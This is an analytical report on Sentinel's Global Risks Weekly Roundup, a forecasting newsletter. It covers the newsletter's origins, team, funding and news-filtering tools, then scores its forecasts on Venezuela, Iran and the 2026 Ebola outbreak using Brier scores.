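# Sentinel's Global Risks Weekly Roundup

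## Who makes the newsletter, who reads it and how it has changed since 2024

The Global Risks Weekly Roundup is a free email newsletter about news that might point to a global catastrophe. Sentinel, a US non-profit, publishes it on its Substack, Sentinel Global Risks Watch. Each issue covers the week's events in geopolitics, the economy, technology and disease, and a small team of forecasters gives probabilities for what might follow some of them. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and programmer, founded Sentinel. Rai Sur, a software engineer who had cofounded a cryptocurrency start-up, joined as cofounder in 2024.

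A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do severe harm across the world, such as a nuclear war, a major pandemic or an AI disaster. Most of what the Roundup covers is far less severe. In its issue for week 36 of 2024, for example, Sentinel (2024) gave several paragraphs to one hospital patient in Missouri who had caught bird flu without known contact with infected animals. The patient recovered, but another such case would have suggested that the virus was starting to pass between people. The forecasters put the chance of finding one in the next two weeks at about 5%.

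That 5% is a judgmental forecast, which means that people weighed the evidence and chose a number rather than fitting a statistical model. In June 2025, on *The Sentinel Podcast*, which Sur hosts, Sempere explained how he estimated the chance that Iran's government would fall by the end of the year. He started from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Afghanistan, Syria, Iraq and arguably Lebanon had all changed regime in the previous 25 years, which he took to imply a chance of 2% to 4% a year for a country in the region. Because Israel had just gone to war with Iran, he thought the chance had to be higher than that, but 50% seemed too high to him. He settled on 25%, while his colleague Vidur Kapur said 15%.

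Disagreement of this kind is normal, and the Roundup reports it. A joint forecast gives the team's combined probability, called the aggregate, followed by the range of individual estimates in brackets. The full bird flu forecast, for example, was 5% (2% to 15%). One outcome can hardly prove such a number right or wrong, so forecasters check their calibration across many forecasts. If they are well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they gave a 20% chance will have happened.

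People who do well on such measures over many questions are called superforecasters, and the forecasting company Good Judgment identifies them from their records. Sempere also cofounded Samotsvety, a group of strong forecasters that won the CSET-Foretell competition by a wide margin. Most of Sentinel's first forecasters came from Samotsvety.

### How Sentinel began

Sentinel grew out of an earlier proposal for a body of reservists for large emergencies. In *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, Sempere credits the idea to Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech, who called it ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team ("longtermist" refers to the view that the far future matters a great deal morally). ALERT was meant to be prestigious and expensive, but several attempts to set it up failed.

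Sempere had read the proposal, and the war in Ukraine gave him a reason to take it up. He and another forecaster, Misha Yagudin, foresaw Russia's February 2022 invasion about two weeks before it happened. They made roughly $19,000 on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. But they were disappointed that they had not been able to help enough people leave Ukraine or Russia, affect the outcome or prepare for it.

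He had also come to think that forecasting works much better over short periods. People may not know the right question to ask about events years ahead, which had made him more pessimistic about forecasting AI in particular. A threat that is weeks or months away is usually recognisable in some form. Samotsvety had published probabilities of nuclear war, and he was also encouraged when people told him that they had used them to make decisions.

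So Sempere proposed a smaller, more casual version of ALERT. The first money, about $10,000, arrived in March 2024 through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. Joel Becker, Isaak Freeman and Leech contributed, and Sempere put in some of his consulting earnings. By July, a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided about $85,000 more.

The old project's organisers sent their would-be reservists a link to a new sign-up form instead of handing over the list, and Sentinel lost well over half of them that way. Nathaniel Cooke, an early collaborator, left because he wanted the group to make decisions democratically and Sempere preferred to delegate quickly. The name also changed because Kulveit insisted on it. Sur joined during 2024, and in an appeal on Manifund that autumn Sempere described getting a cofounder as an important development since the first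 proposal. They both wanted money to go full time, register Sentinel as a non-profit and keep a reserve for emergencies.

### The people behind an issue

Sempere set up Sentinel's forecasting side, which it calls the foresight team, and ran it for a few weeks before handing it to the forecasters, who took weekly turns leading it. Software sifts the news before the forecasters read it. The issues mostly carry the names of Sempere, Kapur, Tolga Bilge and a forecaster who signs as belikewater. Kapur studied medicine and public health and also forecasts for Good Judgment, the RAND research institute and a hedge fund. Bilge is a policy researcher at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. By July 2026 Sentinel listed five people on the foresight team, including a newer member, Leif Sigrúnsson.

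The forecasters work part-time for less than the market rate. In *Sentinel*, a fundraising memo from November, Sur and Sempere (2025) put the cost of five forecasters at about $85,000 a year, out of total spending of around $300,000. Sentinel had about $700,000 towards a budget of about $1.6 million, most of it for additions such as a larger engineering staff and paid specialists on China and biosecurity. Sur and Sempere also wrote that about half the forecasters lean left and half lean right, and argued that this makes a warning more credible to readers on the right. Outsiders can't check the split, but it is an unusual goal for a small non-profit.

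Sur is not listed among the issues' regular authors. He handles leadership and fundraising, and brought experience of running Alongside, a start-up that had raised more than $13 million. He also hosts the interview podcast, which took him a month to set up in 2025. The first episode in one listing of *The Sentinel Podcast*, dated 9 May 2025, is about the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Later guests included Ivan Vendrov, a former AI researcher at Google and Anthropic, on the systems that choose what people see online, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on AI in military command. The series seems to have stalled after the Scharre interview of October 2025, which was still at the top of the streaming service Podimo's listing in June 2026.

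### From private minutes to public newsletter

The Roundup began as weekly minutes that Sempere sent to a group of early supporters while he was setting up Sentinel. The supporters gave feedback and kept the team accountable, and some of them liked the minutes a great deal. Sempere was cautious about this and called the minutes a "byproduct" that the team provided as is. At the time, he saw the team's purpose as noticing a catastrophe early and doing something about it.

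The oldest public issue in Sentinel's index of posts covers week 22 of 2024, at the end of May. The index has an issue for every week from then until 15 June 2026, more than a hundred in all. That is a notable run for a part-time team, and it matters because the newsletter's usefulness depends on someone looking for risks every week.

The early issues were plain. In the one for week 28 of 2024, Sentinel (2024) opened with the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, and said the forecasters did not expect events to spiral into a global catastrophe that week. A list of short news items followed, with only one numerical forecast by the team, an old one that gave Ukraine a 20% chance of joining NATO by 2030.

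Two months later the issues had become longer and more analytical. The issue that covered the Missouri patient had a status, "Greenish", to show how worried the team was, and separate sections on biological, geopolitical, AI and climate risks. It also had a short research essay on mpox, a viral disease then spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The forecasters compared the outbreak with two large Ebola epidemics, each of which had taken a little under two years to contain. From that they estimated that the country and its neighbours would have between 20,000 and 100,000 confirmed mpox cases over the next two years.

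The newsletter got its present name in March 2025. *Explore every episode of the podcast Sentinel Minutes*, a directory page for the audio edition, lists the 10 March issue as "Sentinel minutes #10/2025" and the 17 March issue as "Sentinel's Global Risks Weekly Roundup #11/2025". The numbers give the week and the year. The audio edition, a narrated version of the text that is separate from Sur's interviews, started the same month. Sentinel released the first Roundup in four extra voices, apparently to see which one worked best. It was still releasing the audio edition in March 2026, under the old name Sentinel Minutes.

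The team also began to publish between issues when events were urgent. On 27 March 2025, three of the forecasters published a short piece on the chance of American air strikes on Iran. When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, Sempere and more than thirty others wrote an assessment overnight in a shared document that anyone could edit.

Titles changed at about the same time. Until May 2025 most began with the newsletter's name and the issue number, sometimes followed by a few headlines. Since then the headlines have nearly always come first, so subscribers see the main news in the email's subject line. The title of the 16 June 2025 issue, for example, led with Israel's attack and ended with "Global Risks Weekly Roundup #24/2025". A coloured dot before the headlines shows the team's status for the week.

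Readers can pay for a subscription, but they get nothing extra for it. In June 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter still listed only free issues in its entry for *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*. The name and the style of title had not changed again by spring 2026. The title of Sempere's 20 April issue began with a yellow dot and three headlines and ended with "Global Risks Weekly Roundup #16/2026".

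### Readers

Almost everything known about the readership comes from Sentinel. Sur and Sempere reported that the newsletter grew from 552 subscribers in November 2024 to 3,936 a year later. They counted 21,900 followers on Twitter, where their posts drew between 1,000 and 30,000 views a week. Sentinel does not appear to have published a newer count.

Thirty-nine of the subscribers paid, for a total of $26,100 a year. Sur and Sempere took this as proof that readers find real value in the newsletter. It is some evidence of that, but the average is about $670 a person, far more than most newsletters charge, for material that is free anyway. Such payments look more like donations from a few committed supporters than a price ordinary readers would accept. They also cover less than a tenth of what Sentinel was spending, so the Roundup depends on grants and gifts.

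A warning is most useful to people who can act on it, so who the other readers are matters more than how many there are. Sur and Sempere wrote that they had readers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in the US government (including DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office), and among diplomats and people who direct investment, but they gave no numbers for any of these groups. They also named people and organisations who had "endorsed or amplified" Sentinel on Twitter, though amplifying may mean only sharing a post once. These included the AI researcher Neel Nanda, the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the campaign group PauseAI.

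A few readers have said publicly what they get from the newsletter. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, wrote under Sempere's appeal on Manifund that the minutes had become his main source of news on everything except AI. Pablo Villalobos liked having a single weekly digest of the topics most likely to matter, and suggested that anyone willing to pay for something like *The Economist* should consider supporting it. Luca Righetti singled out the coverage of pandemics. Sempere said that other readers had given up all other news.

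These readers are sympathetic sources, since they were commenting on a request for money. They all say that the Roundup saves them time and keeps them informed, but none mentions making a decision because of it. In a 2025 survey, Sentinel (2025) asked subscribers what they had used its work for and where they worked, but there is no sign that it has published the answers.

### Who acts on a warning

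Sempere and Yagudin had been right about Ukraine, but it had done little good, so from the start Sentinel also had a second team, a group of reservists with varied skills who would act when the forecasters raised the alarm. The model was VaccinateCA, a volunteer project in California during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its members, whom nobody had appointed, telephoned pharmacies to ask which had vaccine and published the answers, helping people find doses that might otherwise have gone to waste. Sentinel's founders thought a small group could do the same in a worse crisis, and do it faster if it was already in touch with people watching for one.

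Several supporters liked the forecasts but had doubts about rapid response. Sevilla wrote that he was more cautious about it, although he was willing to bet on Sempere. Another commenter on the Manifund page, ampdot, asked what equipment, procedures and means of communication the team had. Sur replied that the team had no operating documents yet, but it did have the weekly minutes and a Slack group chat where members could alert one another and coordinate.

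The emergency team had already had its one real trial when Iran fired on Israel in 2024. Sempere writes that the forecasters had warning both a week and a day beforehand, and that part of the team met during and after the attack. The members learned how to assemble faster next time but took no action. VaccinateCA had a problem that people with telephones and a website could solve, but it is hard to say what nine volunteers could usefully have done about a missile attack in the Middle East. The same is true of many of the dangers that the Roundup follows.

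In 2025 Sentinel gave this work less attention, which it attributed to a lack of money. Sur and Sempere still thought that much of their impact would depend on what happened after a warning. They listed four things they would pay for if they had more money, none of which they had funded at that point: an alert system to reach volunteers by text or phone ($130,000), a head of emergency response ($150,000 a year), a $100,000 reserve that they could spend within a day, and three practice drills ($45,000).

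They also described how a warning might work without reservists. Early in 2020 the writer Jacob Falkovich published an essay, *Seeing the Smoke*, which they say mainly aimed to give readers permission to take COVID seriously. Sentinel could build up a reputation in quiet times and risk it on a similar warning when something serious came. On this view the newsletter is no longer a byproduct but Sentinel's way of reaching people with more money, staff and authority, and the result depends on whether they listen.

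The newsletter's older "about" page described Sentinel as "a foresight team and emergency response team". By July 2026, Sentinel introduced itself only as a foresight team and mentioned a "somewhat inactive" emergency response team further down the page. The page named nine members, including Leech, Sur and Sempere, and said Sentinel might hire someone to lead them.

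## How one issue is put together: 20 April 2026

Sempere sent out issue #16/2026 on Monday, 20 April 2026, during a fragile ceasefire between the US and Iran. The issue's three headlines were the American seizure of an Iranian cargo ship, uncertainty over peace talks and the team's estimates for cyberattacks. His is the only name on it, but he attributes the forecasts throughout to "our forecasters".

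The issue begins with an executive summary under three headings: geopolitics, technology and AI, and the economy. Each has a few sentences of news, followed by questions in bold with the team's probabilities. Six of the ten forecasts are on geopolitics, three are on cyberattacks and one is on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

Some subscribers may read little besides the summary. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Sur and Sempere's fundraising memo, said that he read the summary every week. Nearly everything in it comes up again later in the issue with some explanation. The exception is a 41% chance that the Democrats would win the Senate in November's midterm elections. Individual forecasts ranged from 10% to 63%, but the issue gives no reasons for them.

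The rest of the issue covers geopolitics by region, then the economy, then technology and AI. A typical passage links to news reports, explains what the forecasters make of them and ends with a probability. For example, they estimated a 20% (5% to 40%) chance that the US and Iran would still be fighting on the day of the midterms. Sempere explains that the Trump administration wanted to move on, but that Middle Eastern conflicts tend to continue once they have lasted this long. Sempere doesn't explain why these considerations lead to 20% rather than 10% or 35%.

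The coverage is uneven across regions. By Sentinel's timings, the 16-minute audio edition has more than two minutes on the United States, all about a plan to change presidential elections, and 15 seconds on Africa. Those 15 seconds contain one sentence on the war in Sudan and one on a Nigerian air strike that accidentally hit a market and killed at least 100 people. Africa probably gets so little time because the forecasters look for events that could lead to something worse, and they have little new to say each week about a long war. But some readers have given up all other news for the Roundup, and they will get a distorted picture of where people are dying.

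The item closest to a global catastrophe is in the economy section. Sempere cites press reports that the Iran war could leave millions of people hungry, and explains that the closure of the strait and damage to factories had cut fertiliser exports from the Gulf, while higher fuel prices had made tractors more expensive to run. Both reduce harvests and raise food prices worldwide. Many of the countries likely to suffer most also face rising debt payments, which leave them less money for subsidies. The team made no forecasts about this, although it made four about the election plan.

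The Technology and AI section comes last and takes about four minutes. Besides the cyberattack forecasts, it covers a new model from the AI company Anthropic and official reactions to another, Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous to release. It ends with a claim by Ukraine's president that robots had captured a Russian position without soldiers. Sempere says this is, to the best of the team's knowledge, a first in the history of warfare, but one side's account of a battle is weak evidence for such a claim.

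### Headings that come and go

All nine issues from 6 April to 1 June 2026 had sections on geopolitics, the economy, and technology and AI. Six issues also had a section on biorisk (dangerous diseases), and four had one on nature and climate. The 20 April issue was the only one with neither, and the only one without a heading for Europe.

The team presumably drops a heading when it has found nothing worth reporting, but a missing section could also mean that nobody had time to look that week. In a newsletter meant to keep watch for risks, a line such as "nothing notable on disease" would be useful because it would show that the team had looked.

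The layout had changed since the previous autumn. In an issue from early November 2025, Sentinel listed the "top items" first and the forecasts separately, and labelled each bracket "range". By April 2026 the forecasts came directly under the related news, without the label. Sentinel also reported in the November issue that the chance of an American air strike on Venezuela had fallen from 61% to 52% in a week. None of the ten forecasts in the 20 April issue includes an earlier figure, so a new subscriber can't tell whether the team was becoming more or less worried.

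### From millions of articles to one email

A program called Eye of Sauron does the first sorting. It searches for "existentially important news", which Sempere defines in *Eye of Sauron* as events that could kill more than a million people, and their precursors. Sempere and Sur (2024), in *Sentinel Funding Memo*, put the volume at around two million news items a week.

A server collects articles from Google News, GDELT (a database of news from around the world), Wikipedia's page on current events and a Chinese military news site. It also checks smaller sources, such as White House announcements and notices of weapons sales. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then filters out what looks irrelevant, and the server groups similar articles.

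A person then reviews the remaining headlines in a plain text window, where they can open summaries, filter by keyword and mark items as dealt with, individually or in groups. If hundreds of outlets report the seizure of a ship, the reviewer can clear the duplicates with a few keystrokes. The forecasters discuss what is left, and the results go into the Roundup.

The standard of a million deaths describes the software's search better than the team's choice of what to publish. The 20 April issue mentions refunds of American tariffs, for instance, which aren't an obvious precursor of mass death. The forecasters evidently use their own judgment about what readers should know, and the word "precursors" is loose enough to allow that.

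Sentinel has separate tools for social media. In October 2025 it published the code for one that collects posts from chosen Twitter accounts. Users can ask questions about the collected posts or have a language model summarise those on a topic. Sentinel (2025) warns in the accompanying notes that the tool may work less well if it becomes widely known.

The Reddit monitor was newer. In November 2025 Sur and Sempere wrote that they had recently started it and hoped to follow about 100,000 forums for early signs of new diseases, unrest or incidents involving AI. A shallow reading cost about 50 cents a forum, so covering all of them once would cost around $50,000. Sentinel was then spending about $500 a month on such services. To save money, Sentinel runs a cheap model on everything first and uses more expensive ones only on what the first model picks out. The 20 April issue links to the output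 of both monitors.

Anyone can download and inspect Eye of Sauron, but its licence forbids commercial use. It is therefore not strictly open source, though one commenter on the memo thanked the team for making it so. Sempere explains that the code is part of Sentinel's "alpha", a finance term for an edge over competitors.

Sentinel is much less open about the human part of the process. It does not appear to have explained how the forecasters choose among the stories that survive the filters, who writes the questions, or how many people answer each one. It also matters whether forecasters see one another's estimates before giving their own. If they do, their estimates are likely to be closer together, and a narrow range would be weaker evidence of real agreement.

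### Reading "14% (5% to 25%)"

The range after the aggregate seems to run from the lowest individual estimate to the highest. Sempere doesn't define the range in the 20 April issue, but he mentions one forecaster who put the chance of an American civil war under certain conditions at 7%, which is also the top of the published range for that question.

So the range shows how much a handful of forecasters disagree. It is not a confidence interval, which would be a range that probably contains the true value. The Roundup does give confidence intervals for some dates and quantities, and usually labels them. A narrow range, such as 5% to 7%, may only mean that the forecasters made the same assumptions, and one unusual estimate can widen a range even when the others agree closely.

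Sentinel does not seem to have published the formula for the aggregate either. If five forecasters gave 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, the mean and the median (the middle value) would both be 15%. Another common method, the geometric mean of odds, would give about 13.3%. It first converts each probability into odds by dividing it by the probability that the event won't happen, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. It then multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

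That gap is small, but it grows when someone gives a very low estimate. If the forecaster at 5% had said 1%, the median would still be 15% and the mean would fall only to 14.2%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to about 10%. Many questions about catastrophes have estimates around 1%, so the choice of method can change a headline figure considerably.

### The popular vote and civil war

The plan to change presidential elections is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which Virginia had just joined. A candidate needs 270 votes in the Electoral College to become president, and most states give all of theirs to whoever wins the state. Members of the compact promise to give theirs to the winner of the national vote instead, once they have 270 between them. With Virginia, they had 222. Democrats would have won the 2000 and 2016 elections under this system, so Republicans have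 reason to dislike it.

The forecasters gave the compact a 12.5% (10% to 20%) chance of reaching 270 by 7 November 2028, the day of the next presidential election. If it did and the Supreme Court ruled on it, they put the chance that the court would uphold it at 35% (10% to 57%). On the legal question, Sempere writes that state legislatures may decide how to allot their electoral votes, but agreements between states generally need Congress's approval.

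The team then estimated the chance of a US civil war by 2030 at 2% (0.5% to 7%) if the compact reached 270 and stood, and 1.6% (0.45% to 3.5%) if it did not. Much of the difference comes from one forecaster, who gave 2.5% without the compact and 7% with it. Sempere points this out, and without his remark readers might have thought the forecasters agreed that the compact is dangerous.

The episode also suggests how Sentinel combines its forecasts. If five people answered and the aggregate were a plain mean, that forecaster's jump of 4.5 points alone would have raised it by 0.9 points, from 1.6% to 2.5%. With the geometric mean of odds, the same jump raises the aggregate from 1.6% to almost exactly 2%, the published figure.

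Even at face value, the estimates imply that the compact adds very little risk. Multiplying the 12.5% chance that it reaches 270 by the extra 0.4 percentage points gives 0.05 points, or 1 in 2,000, and that assumes the court would let it stand. The 1.6% figure deserved more attention. It is a high probability for a civil war in the world's leading military power within a few years, but the team doesn't define what would count as one or explain why it thinks one is that likely. The main text also omits a third case, in which the compact reaches 270 but the court strikes it down, which could anger people at least as much.

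### The cyberattack estimates

The other set of forecasts responds to worries about AI that can find weaknesses in software. The team gave a 14% (5% to 25%) chance that a cyberattack or a campaign of cyberattacks would cause more than $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027. For comparison, the forecasters pointed to MyDoom, Klez and Sobig, malicious programs that spread by email in the early 2000s. They thought each had caused that much damage.

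If those were the only such cases in about 25 years, the base rate would be roughly 12% a year, and the 14% forecast would be only slightly above the historical average, despite the alarm about AI. But all three date from the first years of mass email, so the rate for recent years would be much lower, and 14% would be well above it. Sempere doesn't say which comparison the team had in mind. He also doesn't name a source for measuring the damage, though estimates of a cyberattack's cost can differ by billions.

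The team gave a 1.6% chance to a much more severe outcome, in which an attack would make the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, close at least 27% lower within ten trading days. The range is 1% to 3.5% in the summary and 1% to 3% in the main text. The team doesn't explain why it chose 27%.

The last estimate is hard to follow. Sempere gives the "aggregate 95th percentile" of the damage as $78 billion ($10 billion to $300 billion), "with a median of $100B". The damage has only a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile, so $100 billion can't be the median of the damage itself. A median that high would also contradict the first forecast, because it would make damage above $15 billion more likely than not.

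Sempere used similar wording in the 30 March issue, where he gave an oil price forecast of $144 "with a median of $140". He explained further down that the forecasters' individual estimates averaged $144 and that the middle one was $140. In the cyberattack sentence, he probably meant that each forecaster named an amount that the damage had a 5% chance of exceeding, and that the middle answer was $100 billion and the combined answer was $78 billion.

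That combined answer can't be a plain mean of five estimates. The lowest was $10 billion, the middle one $100 billion and the highest $300 billion, so the mean would be at least $104 billion. A geometric mean would fit. For example, estimates of $10, $50, $100, $200 and $300 billion have a geometric mean of about $79 billion. Together with the civil war figures, this makes it likely that Sentinel uses geometric means for at least some questions, though a statement from Sentinel would be better evidence.

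Slips like these are understandable in a newsletter that a part-time team writes in a week, and Sempere corrects some of them. On 13 April he told readers that the median he had given the week before for the arrival of AI far better than people at every mental task should have been 2031, not 2039. Another discrepancy has no correction note. The web version of the 13 April issue gives a 48% (20% to 70%) chance that Israel would carry out fewer than 30 air strikes in part of Lebanon in June, while Sentinel's description of the audio edition gives 65% (45% to 80%). One of them may be a later revision, but anyone who wants to score the forecast has to guess which number to use.

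### The coloured dot

The title of the 20 April issue has a yellow dot to show the team's status, but the issue doesn't explain what yellow means. In August 2025, Sentinel gave its status as green and explained that the team wasn't "seeing signals of incoming global catastrophic risks over the short-term". Sentinel does not appear to have published criteria for either colour, or to have said how long the short term is.

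The dot was yellow on 19 January 2026 and green again a week later, when Sentinel's *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026) reported that Trump had ruled out taking Greenland by force. It was also green on 16 February. By 30 March, with the US and Israel at war with Iran, it had turned yellow, and it stayed yellow through the 11 May issue. It was green from 18 May.

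While the dot stayed yellow, Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "whole civilization", the two sides agreed to a ceasefire, and the US began a naval blockade. The danger surely rose and fell, but readers could not see that from the dot. They also can't tell from a yellow dot whether the team is worried about a war, a disease or an AI system, or whether one forecaster wanted a different colour.

Green is easy to misread too. In the August 2025 issue with the green status, the team put the chance of famine in Gaza by the end of the year at 41%. The dot returned to green on 18 May 2026, in the issue that reported the World Health Organization's declaration of an international emergency over Ebola. It was still green a week later, although the forecasters' 90% interval for suspected Ebola deaths by the end of 2026 ran from 3,500 to 200,000. These green ratings may fit the definition, since a disaster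 can kill many people without threatening the whole world. The team can publish ten probabilities in a week, so it could also put one beside the dot, such as the chance of an event that kills a million people within the next three months.

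## How its forecasts on Venezuela, Iran and Ebola turned out

In November 2025, Sur and Sempere reported that Sentinel's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1777. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 52% for something that didn't happen scores 0.52², or 0.2704. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

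A score of 0.1777 is better than guessing, but how good it is depends on the questions. If every question had a 23% chance of resolving yes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.177, since each event that happened would add 0.77² to the total and each one that didn't would add 0.23². If every question had a 2% chance, the same forecaster would average about 0.02. The Roundup includes both uncertain and very unlikely events. In its issue from early November 2025, Sentinel gave a 52% chance of an American airstrike on Venezuela and a 2.2% chance of an American nuclear test explosion before 2027. More questions like the one on nuclear tests would improve the average even if the forecasters became no more skilled.

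Sur and Sempere acknowledged that it was unclear what to compare the score with, because the team doesn't select questions for difficulty. They suggested comparing it with results on AI questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website, or with the scores of individual Samotsvety forecasters, but gave no figures for either. They also didn't say how many forecasts the score was based on. For the imaginary forecaster at 23%, luck alone would typically move the average by about 0.05 over 20 questions and 0.02 over 100. Sentinel does not appear to have published a newer score.

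### Venezuela

In the autumn of 2025 the US was sinking boats it said were carrying drugs from Venezuela, and had sent warships to the Caribbean. The team put the chance of an airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December at 52% (36% to 65%), down from 61% a week earlier. President Trump had denied that an attack was near, although an aircraft carrier was on its way.

At the time, Sentinel noted that Polymarket, a prediction market, was also at 50%. *Prediction markets* (Boz, 2025) recorded that the market's probability on a similar question, about a strike on land or on a Venezuelan military target, fell from 65% on 1 November to about 25% on 10 November. There was no airstrike on land in November, so the team's two forecasts score 0.37 and 0.27, both worse than a 50% forecast would have scored.

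Late in 2025 the team also gave a 71% chance that the US military would attack Venezuela before 2026, and a 69% chance that President Nicolás Maduro would be out of power by the end of March. New Lines Institute's *Global Hotspots Forecast* (2026) says American forces captured Maduro in a major military operation. *Venezuela's Future in Limbo After Catastrophic Quakes* (Smole) dates the capture to 3 January, three days after the deadline in the attack forecast.

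The score for the 71% forecast depends on whether a CIA drone strike counts. Sentinel's *CIA authorized to operate in Venezuela, Trump walks back China tariff threat* (2025) reported that Trump had authorised the CIA in October to carry out covert and lethal operations in the country. At the end of December, American news organisations reported that the CIA had hit a dock on the Venezuelan coast with a drone. The CIA is not part of the military, so on a strict reading the strike doesn't count and the forecast scores 0.50. If the strike does count, the score is 0.08.

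The forecast on Maduro was a clear success. Bremmer (2026), in *The Risk Report*, describes a swift handover to Vice President Delcy Rodríguez. Much of the government survived, but Maduro was out of power, so the 69% forecast scores 0.10. Polymarket's probability for the same deadline seems to have been lower. AllMind AI, a financial news aggregator, reported it as 39%, which would score 0.37, but the AllMind page is undated, so the two numbers may come from different weeks.

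A forecast gets the same Brier score whether the attack comes three days after the deadline or never happens. But the 71% forecast would still have been a useful warning to a reader who left Caracas for the holidays because of it.

### Iran

The team's first test on Iran came in spring 2025, when the US moved about six B-2 bombers to Diego Garcia, an island base within reach of Iran. The B-2 is one of the few aircraft that can carry the largest American bomb for destroying underground sites. On 27 March, Sentinel gave a 36% (25% to 60%) chance of American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities by the end of April. On 14 April, when negotiations had just begun, the team cut its estimate to 15%.

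No strike came in April, so the forecasts score 0.13 and 0.02. The US and Israel bombed Iran that June. The team had been right to see a serious threat in March and to lower the odds for April, but someone who remembered only the 15% might have stopped worrying too early.

In February 2026 Sentinel published a 69% chance of an American strike on Iran before April and a 48% chance of one before July. As worded, these forecasts are inconsistent, because any strike before April is also a strike before July. The July forecast may have depended on a condition that the wording left out, such as no strike before April, or someone may have swapped the numbers. The US and Israel attacked on 28 February, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Drone strikes UAE nuclear plant*. The April forecast scores 0.10 as printed, or 0.27 if the numbers were swapped.

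Once the war had begun, the team's estimates changed quickly. On 30 March, with US Marines arriving in the region and Trump talking about seizing Iran's main oil export terminal, Sempere reported a 66% (55% to 80%) chance that the US would put at least 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July. A week later the estimate was 39% (20% to 55%). A ceasefire followed on 7 April, and when fighting resumed in June, the two sides exchanged strikes but did not fight a ground war. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.44 and 0.15.

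In the 6 April issue, Sempere also roughly calculated what oil traders expected. He supposed that a barrel of Brent crude, then priced at $110, would cost $150 if the war escalated and $80 if it ended. If p is the chance of escalation, then 110 = 150p + 80(1 − p), so p is about 43% and the chance of Trump backing off is about 57%. He warned that this ignored other possibilities, such as a war that carried on sporadically.

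The forecasters gave only a 20% (8% to 42%) chance that the US and Israel would end hostilities by 21 April. The two sides agreed to a two-week truce the day after the forecast. If the truce counts as an end to hostilities, the forecast scores 0.64, the worst of any here. But on 20 April, with the truce officially in force, the team asked whether there would "still be ongoing hostilities" in November, so the forecasters evidently thought that hostilities had not ended. On that reading, the forecast scores 0.04.

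#### The blockade and the strait

On 13 April, the day the US began to blockade Iranian ports, Sentinel estimated a 28% chance (15% to 55%) that the blockade would still be in force on 1 June. By 27 April, it gave a 47% chance (33% to 70%) that the blockade would end before June, which implies a 53% chance that it would still be in force on 1 June.

The blockade probably lasted into June. The agreement that was supposed to end military operations and secure passage through the Strait of Hormuz was still new when S&P Global's *Geopolitical Risk Brief* (2026) appeared on 22 June. If the blockade did last that long, the 28% forecast scores 0.52 and the later estimate 0.22. The team would then have corrected a poor forecast within two weeks, but the outcome needs firmer confirmation.

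On 13 April, Sentinel's team gave a 38% chance (21% to 70%) that traffic through the Strait of Hormuz would be back to 60% of its pre-war level by 1 June. Traffic did not recover to that level in time. Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026) lists 24 June as the busiest day since the war began, with just over 60 ships. The forecast's Brier score is 0.14.

In that late June issue, the team gave a 43% (30% to 62%) chance that traffic would be above half its pre-war level on 15 July. It defined half as a seven-day average of 52 ships a day, which implies a pre-war level of about 104. In April, Sempere had put the pre-war level at around 130, which would raise the threshold to 65 and could change the result if traffic was close to half.

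It probably didn't matter in July. On July 20, S&P Global described a sustained confrontation between the US and Iran that fell short of war and threatened shipping. In early August, Trump was still demanding a deal to reopen the strait, according to Fortune (2026), while Iran's foreign ministry denied negotiating with the US at all.

Those summer reports are also relevant to two forecasts from the 20 April issue, both with a deadline of 3 November. The team gave a 20% chance that hostilities would still be going on then, and a 55% (45% to 64%) chance that ships would have had more than a month of free passage. By early August the 20% looked low, and the strait had only three months left to reopen. Neither forecast has a confirmed result, and both depend on what counts as hostilities or free passage. The team did explain that it would not count passage as free if ships had to pay Iran a toll.

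### Ebola

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026 over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. By then, 88 deaths had been reported. The next day the team forecast the total number of deaths that would be recorded by 13 June. Its combined median was 208, and the individual medians ranged from 185 to 230.

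Health authorities counted suspected Ebola deaths, where the symptoms and circumstances fit the disease, separately from confirmed deaths, which also had a positive laboratory test. The two counts were far apart because few laboratories could do the test. On 29 May, ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, listed 223 suspected deaths and 17 confirmed deaths in Congo in its *Communicable disease threats report week 22 2026* (2026).

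The forecast was too low for suspected deaths and too high for confirmed deaths. Suspected deaths passed 200 within a week, almost three weeks before the deadline. Confirmed deaths had reached only 138 by 12 June, according to Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Update on Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak* (2026), so the median of 208 was about 50% too high. Confirmed deaths passed 208 soon afterwards, and WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) gives 277 deaths among confirmed cases in Congo on 22 June. The error is modest for a forecast made a day after the declaration. The larger fault is that "recorded" could mean either suspected or confirmed deaths.

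On 25 May the team specified that it was forecasting suspected deaths, and gave 90% intervals of 870 to 18,000 by the end of June and 3,500 to 200,000 by the end of the year. A well-calibrated team's 90% intervals should contain the true figure nine times out of ten.

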